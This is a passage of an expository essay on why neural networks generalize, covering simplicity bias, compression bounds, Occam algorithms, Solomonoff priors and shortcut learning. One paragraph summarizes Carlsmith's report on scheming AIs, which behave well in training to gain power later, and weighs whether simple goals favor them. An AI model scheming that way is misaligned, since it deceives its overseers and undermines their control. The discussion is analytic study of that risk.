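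Some of the extra errors at σ = 8 may instead come from training with SGD, which became less accurate with larger starting weights in Peleg and Hein's ReLU networks. Two results suggest that this is not the main cause. The predictions agreed with the training results, and when the researchers approximated exact Bayesian sampling with a very wide network, training only its last layer, the results were close to those of ordinary training.

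### From Boolean functions to images

Mingard and colleagues looked for the same pattern in networks with layers of 200 tanh units, trained on 1,000 images from MNIST or 5,000 from CIFAR10. Errors on new images rose with σ and with the number of layers, both of which push the network further into the chaotic regime. On MNIST, they also corrupted a quarter or half of the training labels to make the target more complex. This narrowed the gap in error between the networks with the weaker preference and the others, as complex Boolean targets had. The researchers could not calculate the likelihood for tasks this large, so they could only compare the overall patterns.

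These experiments are much simpler than training a large language model. The Boolean task has only 128 possible inputs, half of them in the training set, and the researchers chose the target and knew its complexity. For a language model, no one can list the possible inputs, count how often random weights produce each function, or measure the complexity of the target. Networks deep in the chaotic regime are also rare in practice, so the experiments compare a normal network with an artificially bad one.

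Mingard and colleagues try to explain only why networks with so much capacity generalize at all, not why some generalize better than others. They think much recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that training adds. The experiments are good evidence that a network can lose its ability to generalize when its preference for simplicity becomes too weak, but they give little reason to think a stronger preference would improve an ordinary network.

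### Learning a bias for each task

Some tasks may call for a weaker preference for simplicity than ordinary networks have. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, a 2025 follow-up to *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues searched for the activation function that works best on each dataset. They represented each function by its value at about 50 inputs, typically between −5 and 5, and joined these points with straight lines. This can approximate smooth curves, waves and sudden jumps.

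The search's inner loop trains a network from new random weights while the activation function stays fixed. The outer loop then adjusts the heights to reduce the loss on examples held back from that training, and draws new weights and a new split of the data for the next round. The search therefore optimizes only for good prediction. The researchers measured complexity afterward by following the output along straight lines between training examples and adding up all its rises and falls. An output that goes from 0 to 1 scores 1, and one that goes from 0 to 1, back to 0 and up to 1 again scores 3.

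On four image-classification datasets, the learned functions did little better than ReLU. When the search started from a ReLU, it ended at a slightly smoothed version that closely resembles the GeLU, a widely used activation function. When it started from zero, it found wave-like functions that worked about equally well.

The results changed when the network was given the same images but had to output the class as a number, rather than choose among ten classes. The researchers rounded this number to the nearest class. This task is harder for a smooth function because an output that changes gradually between an image of a 3 and an image of an 8, for instance, passes through 4, 5, 6 and 7. Learned activation functions now gave clearly better accuracy than ReLU, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions. Accuracy and complexity showed no such relationship in classification.

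Teney and colleagues also tested 16 tabular datasets, in which each example is a row of separate values such as dates and categories. ReLU networks generally did worse there than boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees. With learned activation functions, the networks matched the trees. Learning a separate function for each column worked best and sometimes put the networks ahead. These networks learned sharp boundaries at particular values of single columns, much as trees do.

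The best level of complexity varied across tabular datasets. On some it was low, and ReLU networks did well. Complexity only partly explained accuracy, since on one image dataset, networks with equal complexity but different activation functions differed in accuracy.

The largest reported gains were on 22 algorithmic tasks, such as modular arithmetic. For addition modulo 27, networks with a learned activation function reached high test accuracy in about a tenth of the training steps that ReLU networks needed. The functions learned for modular addition look like sine waves whose frequency depends on the modulus, so they repeat much as the task does. Each function's score was based on its speed on easy tasks and its accuracy on hard ones, relative to the best result for each task. ReLU averaged 19.9%, and a single function learned on all 22 tasks averaged 61.5%. Functions learned on one task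 averaged 54.0% across all 22, and the lowest average among them was 22.2%, still above ReLU's.

The gains seem to depend on whether ReLU's preference suits the task. Some of the gain could come from extra tuning, since each learned function has about 50 adjustable heights and ReLU has none. But the same tuning barely improved image classification, and on the tabular data, adjusting a single number, the steepness of a tanh, also improved results.

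### Noisy tables and simple models

The finding that many tables need complex functions seems to conflict with experience in medicine, lending and criminal justice, where simple models often predict as well as complex ones. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, explain that experience by the number of good models. They define the Rashomon set as all the models whose training error is within a small margin of the best model's. (The name comes from a film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes.) Suppose that a fraction r of all models is in this set, and that N of the models are simple. If the simple ones were a random sample, the probability that at least one of them is good would be about

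1 − (1 − r)^N

If r is 1%, about 460 simple models are enough for a 99% chance. The researchers acknowledge that simple models are not a random sample, but the argument also works if the simple models are spread widely enough among the others.

Noise is one reason why so many models can be about equally good. Whether someone commits a crime within two years of leaving prison depends partly on later events, such as finding a job, that no table could contain. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how such noise leads to simpler models. Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of examples, and then 20% of the labels flip at random. Its measured error rises to 23%, and on 100 examples the typical chance fluctuation in that error grows from about 2.2 to 4.2 percentage points. Among many flexible models, some will then fit the training data well by luck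 and do worse on new data. An analyst who checks models on held-out data will notice this and choose a simpler class of models.

On four real datasets, the tree depth that gave the best held-out results fell as the researchers added noise. Across 19 datasets, near-best models made up a larger share of simple classes than of complex ones. When the researchers kept the depth at four and added noise to 12 datasets, the number of near-best trees rose on average. Semenova and colleagues note that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets (sets of near-best models) rests mostly on experiments like these. A large share of near-best models does not show that a class predicts well, because the share compares each model only with the best in its own class. If every model in a class is equally bad, the share is 100%. Only testing on held-out data can show that a simple class predicts as well as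 a complex one.

Despite these results, the true rule behind a noisy table could be complex. A simple model can match a complex one because the data contain too little information to identify the complex rule, and with more data the complex model might do better. Mingard and colleagues similarly point out that noise can make it worthwhile to favor functions simpler than the true one.

The two groups also mean different things by "simple". A tree with three splits is a short rule, but its output jumps at every threshold, while ReLU networks tend to produce smoother functions. The values to be predicted from a table can therefore change too abruptly for a ReLU network, even though a short tree predicts them well. In that case, a preference for the right kind of function helps. Teney and colleagues consider it an open problem to predict before training which network design will suit a dataset.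 For now, researchers have to train several designs and compare them on held-out examples.

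## Whether simplicity explains good prediction

When Mingard and colleagues weakened a network's preference for simple functions, the network predicted simple targets less accurately. The preference therefore affects accuracy, but it is less clear that simplicity explains it. "Simplicity" could just be a familiar name for a bias that happens to suit the data. Some researchers answer that networks predict well because they favor compressible functions and real data are compressible. Critics reply that the theorems linking simplicity to good prediction apply to whole classes of functions, and that nobody has proved a comparable result for the simplicity of a single function.

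### Flexible networks and compressible data

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that networks generalize because they combine the flexibility to represent almost any function with a bias toward low Kolmogorov complexity. He recommends the same combination for general-purpose learners. He also co-wrote the no-free-lunch paper by Goldblum and colleagues, which supports the argument with measurements of both data and networks.

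The group compressed two datasets with bzip2, a standard compression program, and added the size of the decompression program to each compressed size. They then shuffled the data and compressed it again.

| Dataset | Compressed size | Compressed size after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon product reviews | 393.2 MB | 836.7 MB |
| LibriSpeech (recorded speech) | 8.36 GB | 9.69 GB |

Shuffling destroys the patterns in the order of the data, so the difference in compressed size before and after shuffling shows how much those patterns help compression. They reduce the size by 53% for the reviews but only 14% for the speech. Like other compression scores, these sizes are only upper limits on the true complexity.

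These figures describe the inputs, but a classifier needs a simple rule from inputs to labels. To measure how simple the labels are, Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks as compressors. If a network gives the correct label probability p, a standard code can store that label in about log₂(1/p) bits. With ten equally common classes, a label takes 3.32 bits without a network, but only 0.15 bits if the network gives it a probability of 90%. The total also includes a description of the network and the decoding program, which took about 2.5 kilobytes. Even with these included, the networks greatly compressed the labels of most of the tabular datasets tested and of two image collections. Random labels can't be compressed this way, and the researchers proved that no classifier is likely to do much better than guessing on them unless its own description grows with the dataset.

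They also tested whether a network designed for images would work on other data. They took tables on topics such as flight delays and advertising clicks, turned each row into an image with one pixel per column, and trained small convolutional networks on the images. These networks detect patterns among neighboring pixels, and they still predicted well even though the neighboring pixels here came from unrelated columns.

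To test language models, the group generated number sequences from small formulas that combine the number 2 and the position i by addition, multiplication and whole-number division. For example, the formula (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, assigned to a sequence fell roughly exponentially with the complexity of the sequence's shortest formula. The largest version, with 175 billion weights, assigned simple sequences more probability than much smaller versions did.

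GPT-3 had already trained on a huge amount of text, so this result partly reflects its training data. Copies of GPT-2 with random weights avoid that problem. The researchers had them produce sequences of ten symbols, and defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated. These untrained copies produced low-complexity sequences far more often than high-complexity ones, and trained copies favored the low-complexity sequences even more strongly. The test measures only repetition, so it provides little evidence about whether the models also favor sequences that other short programs can generate.

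The group also built learners that follow Wilson's recommendation. One fitted high-degree polynomials with a penalty that grew with the square of each term's degree. It did at least as well as a low-degree polynomial when data were scarce and as a high-degree one when data were plentiful. Another blended the outputs of a small image network and a large one, with a penalty on the large network's share, and did well on both small and large image collections. These examples show that the approach can work, but because the researchers chose the penalties themselves, they don't show that ordinary networks work this way.

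### What the classical theorems guarantee

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this account uses "simplicity" in a different sense from the theory it is supposed to replace. Classical learning theory requires a whole class of functions to be simple, as measured by its capacity, which is how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary labels. For two-class problems, capacity is usually defined as the largest number of points for which the class can produce every possible labeling.

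Straight lines in a plane have a capacity of three. If three points are not in a row, some line can separate them for each of the eight ways to assign two labels. This is not possible for any set of four points. For example, no line separates one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair, which is why a single threshold unit cannot compute "exactly one of a and b".

In 1971, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis proved that finite capacity is both necessary and sufficient for a guarantee that covers every function in the class at once, whatever the source of the examples. With enough independent examples, each function's training error is probably close to its true error, which is its error on new examples from the same source. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, give a later version for functions that fit every training example.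 If the capacity is d, then with probability at least 1 − δ, all such functions have a true error of at most ε once the number of examples m reaches

m ≥ max[(4/ε) log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε)]

This comes to about 1,700 examples for straight lines, with an error of 10% and a confidence of 95%. It comes to about 560 million for a class with a capacity of one million. Such bounds hold even for the worst possible source of data, so fewer examples are often enough in practice.

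The guarantee covers only the gap between training error and true error, and both can be large. If no line separates the data well, the theorem ensures only that the training error will be high too. Someone still has to choose a class of functions that contains a good one. A learner can reduce this difficulty by using a series of classes of increasing capacity and minimizing the training error plus a penalty for capacity, which trades fit for simplicity. Sterkenburg and colleagues emphasize that neither version, with one class or a series, assumes that the world is simple.

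Capacity can be infinite even when every function in the class has a short formula, as with the one-parameter curves sin(αx) described earlier. These curves can fit any labels because the digits of α can store them. For example, setting α = 1011π makes the curve negative at 0.1, positive at 0.01 and negative at 0.001. The tens digit of 1011 determines the sign at 0.1, the hundreds digit the sign at 0.01, and the thousands digit the sign at 0.001, with 1 giving a negative value and 0 a positive one. Each further point needs one more digit.

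A class of functions can also have low capacity when the individual functions are complicated. Suppose we generate 1,024 truth tables of 128 bits each by tossing a coin. Almost none of these functions has a short description, but the class has a capacity of at most ten, because producing every labeling of 11 points would take 2,048 functions. The classical guarantee is the same for this class as for any other of that capacity.

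Networks that can fit random labels have too much capacity for these theorems to explain their accuracy. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, researchers offering newer explanations identify a bias in training, such as a preference for small norms or smooth functions, call it a preference for simplicity, and assume that such a preference leads to good predictions. The critics argue that this last assumption is unproven, so the newer explanations rely on the word "simplicity" where earlier ones relied on a theorem.

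### A guarantee for a single function

The best counterexample to this criticism is a bound that depends on the description length of the one function the learner chooses. For a function fixed before the data come in, the probability that its true error exceeds its training error on m examples by more than t is at most e^(−2mt²). But a learner chooses its function after seeing the data, so the bound must hold for all the candidates at once.

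The proof does this by dividing up the allowed probability of failure, δ, in advance. A function whose codeword has K bits gets a share of δ × 2^(−K). As long as no codeword is the beginning of another, these shares add up to at most δ. Setting e^(−2mt²) equal to a function's share and solving for t gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)]

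The table shows the added term for 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05.

| Description length K (bits) | Added term |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 0.24 |
| 100,000 | 0.76 |
| 173,000 | 1.00 |

A function of 10,000 bits that fits all 60,000 examples is therefore wrong on at most about 24% of new ones. Above 173,000 bits, the bound guarantees nothing. A network with a million weights stored at 32 bits each takes 32 million bits, so it must be compressed extremely for the bound to be useful.

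On tabular data, Goldblum and colleagues trained only 250 to 2,000 adjustable numbers, with a random scheme spreading them over all the network's weights, and then rounded the numbers. They report that the resulting bounds on test error nearly matched the actual test error, and conclude that a preference for low complexity almost entirely explains the networks' accuracy on this data. But the bounds are for these compressed networks, and a network trained in the ordinary way might compress much less well, even if it predicts better.

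Unlike capacity, this kind of bound can distinguish a network trained on true labels from the same design trained on random ones. Fitting random labels for CIFAR10's 50,000 training images takes a function of about 166,000 bits, which makes the added term greater than 1 and the bound useless. With the true labels, the bound can be useful if training finds a compressible function. Capacity is the same in both cases because it depends only on the network design.

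The bound is less useful when labels are noisy. Suppose a two-class dataset has 60,000 examples and a random 10% of the labels are wrong. A function that fits every label has to encode which ones are wrong, and this alone takes about 28,000 bits. The bound's added term is then at least 0.40, although the function's error on new examples could be much lower. The bound therefore can't explain how a network can fit noise perfectly and still predict well, which was a large part of the original puzzle.

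### Why the code has to suit the problem

The proof works for any code that someone fixes before seeing the data, whether or not the short codewords go to simple functions. For example, suppose a code for functions of seven yes-or-no inputs gives short codewords to functions with short formulas. We can make a second code by tossing a coin 128 times, once for each row of the truth table. The second code encodes a function by reversing its output on every row where the coin landed heads, then applying the first code. Its short codewords go to functions that look random.

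If the target takes 20 bits in the first code, it will almost certainly take about 130 in the second. With 100 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound on the target's error is 29% in the first code and 68% in the second. Both bounds are valid, but 68% is worse than guessing. If the target had been a simple function with its outputs reversed according to the same coin tosses, the second code would have given the better bound. A tight bound therefore depends on a code that suits the problem, and the theorem does not specify which code that is.

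Mingard and colleagues noted that the simpler bound for a fixed number of functions does not depend on how complicated those functions are. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), uses a similar point to dispute the common claim that such results prove Occam's razor. He argues that a learner restricted to elaborate rules in one particular style would benefit just as much, in a passage that the forum user cousin_it quotes from his notes.

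An example from Goldblum and colleagues illustrates this, although they use it for another purpose. Suppose someone has 100 million trained models and picks the one that does best on 20,000 held-out examples. With more than 99% probability, its error on those examples is within 3.4 percentage points of its true error. The calculation gives every model the same prior weight, regardless of how simple it is.

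Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that bounds for individual functions can give useful numbers, but reply that this happens only if the functions that fit the data have short descriptions in the chosen code, which is an assumption about the problem. Goldblum's bounds use a compression method whose developers justify it by pointing to the large amount of structure in real datasets. The critics think this structure is what needs to be explained.

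The simplicity bound resembles the classical theorems more than the critics suggest. If a function with a short codeword fits the data, the bound holds without any assumption that the world is simple. That assumption is needed only to expect that such a function exists, and the classical theorems need a similar assumption that the chosen class contains a good function. There are also fewer than 2^(K+1) functions with codewords of at most K bits, so the bound is itself a result about small classes. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that the theorem Wilson relies on is essentially a textbook version of the classical method that penalizes capacity.

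The bound can therefore show that a particular compressed network will predict well. Explaining why networks in general predict well also requires knowing why short functions fit real data and why training finds them.

### The dispute over Occam algorithms

Philosophers have had a similar argument about Occam algorithms, which Anselm Blumer and colleagues introduced in 1987. Their starting point was the problem of finding the shortest function that fits the data, which for some kinds of function is too hard for any known efficient method. An Occam algorithm only has to find a fairly short one. If the target has a description of ℓ bits, the algorithm must quickly find a function that fits all m examples and has a description of at most

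ℓ^c × m^α bits

where c is at least 1 and α is at least 0 but less than 1. The permitted length therefore grows more slowly than the number of examples. For instance, with ℓ = 100, c = 1 and α = 0.5, the algorithm may use 100,000 bits for a million examples and a million bits for 100 million. For a function that fits every example, the standard bound on its error (at 95% confidence) then falls from 6.9% to 0.69%. Blumer and colleagues proved that any class of functions with an Occam algorithm is efficiently learnable, and it is tempting to read this as a defense of Occam's razor.

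The philosopher Daniel Herrmann rejected that reading in 2020. As Keinath-Esmail and Louis summarize his argument, the proof uses only the number of functions the algorithm considers, so an "Anti-Occam" algorithm that considered the same number of the most complex functions would do as well. Herrmann added that description length depends on the choice of language. He also argued that nobody knows in advance whether the target is among the short functions, so using the algorithm requires a tacit assumption that some short function resembles the target closely enough to fit the data.

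Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that a class often has no most complex functions, because descriptions may have no maximum length. They also deny that Occam algorithms need Herrmann's extra assumption. The length limit is never below the target's length, so the algorithm can always consider the target. If the target's length is unknown, one can start from zero and raise the limit until a function fits. A learner that considers some other small set of functions needs prior knowledge to ensure the set contains the target or something close to it.

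The reply shows that Anti-Occam algorithms are a poor substitute for Occam algorithms in practice, but it does not refute Herrmann's main point, as Keinath-Esmail and Louis largely acknowledge. Raising a limit step by step works for any list of functions that has a beginning. If the target is the millionth function on the list, the learner needs about 20 bits to identify it, whether the list runs from short to long or in some other order. Ordering by length is convenient when nothing else is known, and it works quickly when the target is short. Keinath-Esmail and Louis conclude that Occam algorithms have practical value but do not show that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true.

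They regard simplicity's dependence on language as a real feature of learning. For example, finding a rule made of a fixed number of ANDs joined by ORs can be intractable, but the same data become easy to fit if the learner may write its rule as ORs joined by ANDs. The choice of language therefore affects both which functions count as simple and how fast a computer can learn.

### What Solomonoff's prior guarantees

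Wilson, like Mingard and colleagues, also compares networks to prediction with Solomonoff's prior. This method does have a strong guarantee, and Sterkenburg examines where it comes from. Suppose a predictor averages the predictions of many others, and predictor i starts with a weight of w_i. The average gives any sequence at least w_i times the probability that predictor i gives it, because predictor i contributes that much on its own. If each prediction costs log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability it gave to what actually happened, then on every sequence

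total cost of the average ≤ total cost of predictor i + log₂(1/w_i)

A predictor with a starting weight of 2^(−20), for example, can beat the average by at most 20 bits in total, even over a million predictions. The proof needs only a weight above zero, so the same 20-bit limit would apply to an extremely long program given that weight.

Sterkenburg concludes that the method is reliable because every candidate gets some weight, and that it is unclear what Occam's razor adds. He also cites a theorem that one can construct the same family of priors without feeding the programs fair coin flips. A program's weight is then no longer tied to its length, but the guarantee of reliability remains.

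Favoring short programs does affect the bound on a predictor's total extra loss. The bound might be 20 bits if a short program generates the data and 10,000 bits if a long one does, and that difference matters a great deal when data are limited. The preference therefore helps if short programs generate the sequences people want to predict, which is again an assumption about the data.

The comparison between Solomonoff's method and real networks is even weaker. For any computable predictor, Putnam's construction gives a data sequence that it fails to predict, so no network has Solomonoff's universal guarantee. Sterkenburg adds that any computable predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's method under some choice of programming language. He finds it interesting that networks favor functions similar to those favored by a common compression method. He sees this as a starting point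 for asking which kinds of data suit that preference, and he thinks Solomonoff's theory does not answer that question.

### When "simple" only means "probable"

The coding method behind the upper bound for random weights works for any prior. It gives probable functions short codewords, so the functions that a prior favors are always "simple" in some code. In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might behave well during training in order to gain power later, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this trivial simplicity. Occam's razor is the substantive claim that hypotheses that are simple by some independent measure are more likely to be true. Carlsmith uses the distinction to examine an argument that training favors such schemers because their goals can be simple. Many different goals could motivate scheming, but that does not show that any one of them has a short description. The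 better version of the argument is that a wide choice of goals makes it easier for training to find a simple one. Carlsmith accepts that schemers probably can have simpler goals but thinks the advantage is small. If a model already represents 2^50 concepts, singling one out as its goal takes about 50 bits. At one weight per bit, that is 50 weights, or a twenty-billionth of a trillion-weight model. This comparison might understate the advantage, since under a prior that halves with every bit, a goal that is 50 bits shorter is about 10^15 times more probable. The size of the effect therefore depends on how strongly training favors each saved bit, which nobody has measured for goals. Carlsmith also notes that a preference for simplicity may help a model learn facts because the facts are simple, but that there are no "true goals" for it to match in the same way.

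### Why real data might suit the preference

If simplicity alone does not guarantee good predictions, the explanation for them has to include something about the data. Keinath-Esmail and Louis think the main question about modern AI is why the data people care about are so simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss several possible answers without endorsing any.

The most general answer is that the world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, for instance, proposes as a basic principle of reasoning that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Sterkenburg and colleagues find such a sweeping assumption hard to believe. Treating the success of machine learning as evidence that the world is simple would not explain that success.

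Shalizi is more dismissive. In his notebook entry *Occam's Razor* (2016), he writes that experience contradicts the hope that simpler theories are more likely to be true. He prefers the philosopher Kevin Kelly's view that the razor guides inquiry. On this view, researchers who always adopt the simplest theory that fits the evidence reach the truth faster than those who add unnecessary complications, even if the truth is complicated. Shalizi concedes that the proofs so far rely on unconvincing definitions of "complexity" and "faster". This defense also concerns how researchers approach the truth over time, so it does not explain why a network predicts well after training on one fixed dataset.

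The measurements by Goldblum and colleagues give only limited support to the idea that data are simple. The bzip2 results do not depend on neural networks, but they cover only the inputs, not the rule for labeling them. The label results do cover that rule, but the compressors were themselves networks, so the results show that labels are simple when a network encodes them, which is close to showing that networks can learn them. An independent test would measure the complexity of the labeling rule without using a network, then check whether that complexity predicts how well networks perform.

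Datasets may also be simple because of how people collect them. Someone building an image collection chooses the categories, discards ambiguous pictures and puts everything in the same format. Sterkenburg and colleagues suggest that collecting and organizing data this way may leave simple patterns for a flexible learner to find. They don't mean that people put specific patterns in by hand, since an image network still has to find its patterns in raw pixel values. They note that this explanation works less well for language models, whose training text comes from the internet with comparatively little preparation. But people wrote that text to be understood, which might create regularities without any effort by the researchers.

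The most modest answer is that each kind of data has its own structure, and a bias works where it matches that structure. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss work by the philosophers Robert Batterman and James Woodward, who argue that natural images have particular statistical properties, such as correlations among many pixels at once and power-law patterns, which vary regularly with scale. Batterman and Woodward think deep networks succeed on images because the networks are good at finding this structure, but it is not clear that the two philosophers would call it simplicity. They leave open whether other kinds of data have the same properties, so their explanation could still be fairly general.

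Sterkenburg and colleagues call this answer a retreat, because it replaces one general principle with separate studies of each kind of data. Still, it is the answer that best fits the experiments by Teney and colleagues, in which the most suitable activation function varied with the task. The convolutional networks predicted well on tables, which suggests that different kinds of data share some structure, but that does not make one design the best for all of them.

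## When the simple pattern is not the cause

So far, good prediction has meant accuracy on new examples from the same source as the training data. A network can achieve this by using a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of photographs in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. A network can tell the animals apart by the color of the landscape, and will then misclassify a cow on a beach. Similarly, in one collection of chest X-rays, many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin drain in place to treat it. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) points out that a classifier can learn to detect the drain, which makes it less accurate on untreated patients.

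A preference for simplicity makes a model more likely to rely on a shortcut when the shortcut is easier to compute than the feature that determines the label. For example, a model can detect a green background by little more than averaging pixel colors, but it needs many steps to recognize the shape of a cow. Texture can also mislead a model this way. Jo and Bengio, whose work is described in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), found that convolutional networks depend so heavily on surface statistics that filtering certain frequencies in the training images sharply lowered test accuracy. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) expect the problem to grow as tasks get harder, because a complicated task allows more misleading patterns that are simpler than the right one.

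### How long a misleading cue lasts

The earlier formula for how quickly evidence overtakes a head start also applies to shortcuts. Suppose a hospital's marking on its X-rays predicts the right diagnosis 95% of the time and takes 10 bits to describe. The causal feature, the visible sign of the disease, is always right but takes 300 bits. The marking therefore has a head start of 290 bits.

A learner that relies on the cue does best to give the cue's answer a probability of 95%. This costs 0.074 bits when the cue is right and 4.32 bits when it is wrong, so the average loss per example is

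0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.32 ≈ 0.286 bits

The causal feature has zero loss, so it overtakes the cue after 290 / 0.286, or about 1,000, examples. About three quarters of the cue's loss comes from the 5% of examples where it fails. The more reliable the cue is, the more examples the causal feature needs to overtake it.

| How often the cue is right | Bits lost per example | Examples until the causal feature leads |
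|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.722 | 400 |
| 95% | 0.286 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 0.081 | 3,600 |
| 99.9% | 0.011 | 25,000 |
| 100% | 0 | Never |

If the cue never fails in training, more data of the same kind can't distinguish it from the causal feature. Held-out examples from the same source can't either, because the cue is right on those too. Someone has to supply examples on which the two predict different labels. In a dataset where the cue was right only half the time, the cue would lose a full bit per example, and the causal feature would lead after 290 examples.

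### Networks that use only the simplest feature

This calculation describes an ideal learner that weighs description length against fit. Trained networks can be more stubborn, as Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They built datasets in which several features predict the label and differ in simplicity, which they measured by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of a feature. For a linear feature, one class has high values and the other has low values, so a single cut separates them. For a five-slab feature, the classes alternate in five separate bands, which takes four cuts. (A short program can describe either pattern, so this is a different kind of simplicity from low Kolmogorov complexity.)

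In one dataset, each example consisted of one linear feature and 49 five-slab features, any one of which was enough to determine the label. To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled the values of some features among the test examples. Shuffling the linear feature lowered the network's score for ranking positive examples above negative ones to 0.5, chance level, while shuffling all 49 others left it at a perfect 1.0. When the researchers removed the linear feature from the data, networks learned the five-slab features and reached 100% accuracy, so they had enough capacity and examples to learn them. A wide network used only the simple feature even when the data had 249 complex ones.

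The same thing happened with images. Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten digit above a CIFAR10 photograph, pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks classified these pairs perfectly using only the digit, and shuffling the photographs did not change their answers. One of them, GoogLeNet, could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs.

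In a further experiment, the simple feature was less accurate than the complex ones. The linear feature was uninformative for 10% of the examples, so a model using it alone could reach at most 95% accuracy, while a model using any one of the other features, now with seven slabs, could reach 100%. Networks of six sizes scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new examples and still relied only on the linear feature. A preference for simplicity therefore lowered accuracy even when conditions did not change between training and testing. The researchers tried many combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay, but none solved the problem.

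An ideal learner would eventually switch to the better features. These networks may not have switched because they memorized the examples that the linear feature gets wrong. Their training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, higher than the linear feature alone allows. Once a network has memorized most of those examples, little training error remains for a better feature to reduce.

Two common methods for making networks more reliable, ensembles and adversarial training, did not help much and still left the complex features unused. An ensemble averages several independently trained networks, and adversarial training adds slightly altered examples designed to fool the network. Reliance on one feature also makes a network easier to fool. When the researchers searched for a single small change that would make a network misclassify many inputs, over 99% of the change they found fell on the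 simplest feature.

These datasets are artificial, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the results hold more widely. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) say that researchers rely on partly synthetic data because "feature" has no general definition. They propose a rigorous one, but only for networks with one hidden layer. In real data, the harm may not require an obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* reports that networks can perform worse on some groups than others even when the data is balanced, simply because one group's examples are more complex for the model.

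### How the amount of data changes the outcome

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested whether the crossover calculation can predict what real networks do. Like Goldblum and colleagues when they compressed labels, they count the bits needed to describe a model as well as the bits needed to encode the labels with its help. For N examples, the expected total is

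total bits = bits to describe the model + N × average bits per label

Only the second term grows with N, so more accurate models become worthwhile as the dataset grows.

This has an unexpected consequence when the most accurate model is not the causal one. Suppose that a model based on background color takes 10 bits to describe and predicts the recorded label 75% of the time. A model based on the causal feature takes 300 bits and predicts it only 90% of the time, because some labels are wrong. Each image also has one of many serial numbers, and a lookup table from serial numbers to labels takes 3,000 bits and gives the recorded label every time. The table below shows the total number of bits for each model.

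| Examples | Background color | Causal feature | Serial numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | **416** | 535 | 3,000 |
| 2,000 | 1,633 | **1,238** | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 8,123 | 4,990 | **3,000** |

The causal feature gives the shortest total only between about 850 and 5,800 examples. With fewer examples, a preference for simplicity favors a shortcut. Within the range, the same preference rules out a different shortcut, the table of serial numbers, because the table adds more length than it saves. Beyond 5,800 examples, the table saves more than it adds, so the learner switches to it and will fail as soon as new serial numbers appear.

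To test this on networks, Marty and colleagues measured each feature's complexity in bits. For each feature, they trained networks from scratch on increasing amounts of data in which only that feature predicted the label. At each stage, they calculated how many extra bits it took to encode new labels compared with using the fully trained network, then added up the extra bits. If the excess averages 0.3 bits per label over the first 1,000 examples and is negligible after that, the feature's complexity is 300 bits. A feature is simple by this measure if the network can learn it from few examples.

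The task was to decide whether a handwritten digit was 5 or higher. The digits came from EMNIST, a larger relative of MNIST, and the networks had two hidden layers of 256 units. In one version, the digit's shape always determined the label, and its color matched the label 75% of the time. Networks relied on color when trained on small datasets and on shape when trained on larger ones.

In the other version, the shortcut was the complicated pattern. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so the digit's shape could predict at most 85% of them. They also divided the images between two environments in which the colors had opposite meanings, so color alone was useless. But each image carried a watermark, a column of black and white pixels drawn from one of 50 patterns for its environment. A network that memorized all 100 patterns could work out what the color meant and predict every label.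 Networks trained on a moderate amount of data relied on shape, while those trained on more data relied on the watermark and color instead. With more watermark patterns, it took more data for networks to make this switch, as the theory predicts.

Across all configurations, the predicted and observed dataset sizes for the switch had a correlation of 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden change. The correlation is also less surprising because the predictions come from the learning curves of the same kind of network. The experiments show that how quickly a network learns each feature separately is a good guide to which one it will use when several are available. They don't show that the network minimizes description length in any more general sense.

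Marty and colleagues note that limiting the amount of training data can act as regularization. This would be hard in practice, because choosing the right amount requires knowing which features the data contain and how complex each one is. Choosing the right amount may also not be enough, since the networks trained on Shah and colleagues' noisy dataset stayed with the simple feature although they had enough data to learn the better ones. Marty and colleagues acknowledge that real features often overlap and are only partly predictive, so a network may blend them instead of choosing one.

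### Training in several environments

When a shortcut is simple and perfectly reliable in training, the data give no reason to reject it, so any remedy has to add information. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) adds a record of the environment each example came from, such as the country or hospital. Researchers usually lose this record when they shuffle their data before training and testing. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that the record can be used to separate a stable pattern from a shortcut. For example, if 80% of the cows in one country and 90% in another stand in green pastures, the link between cows and grass varies between the countries, while the shape of a cow stays the same.

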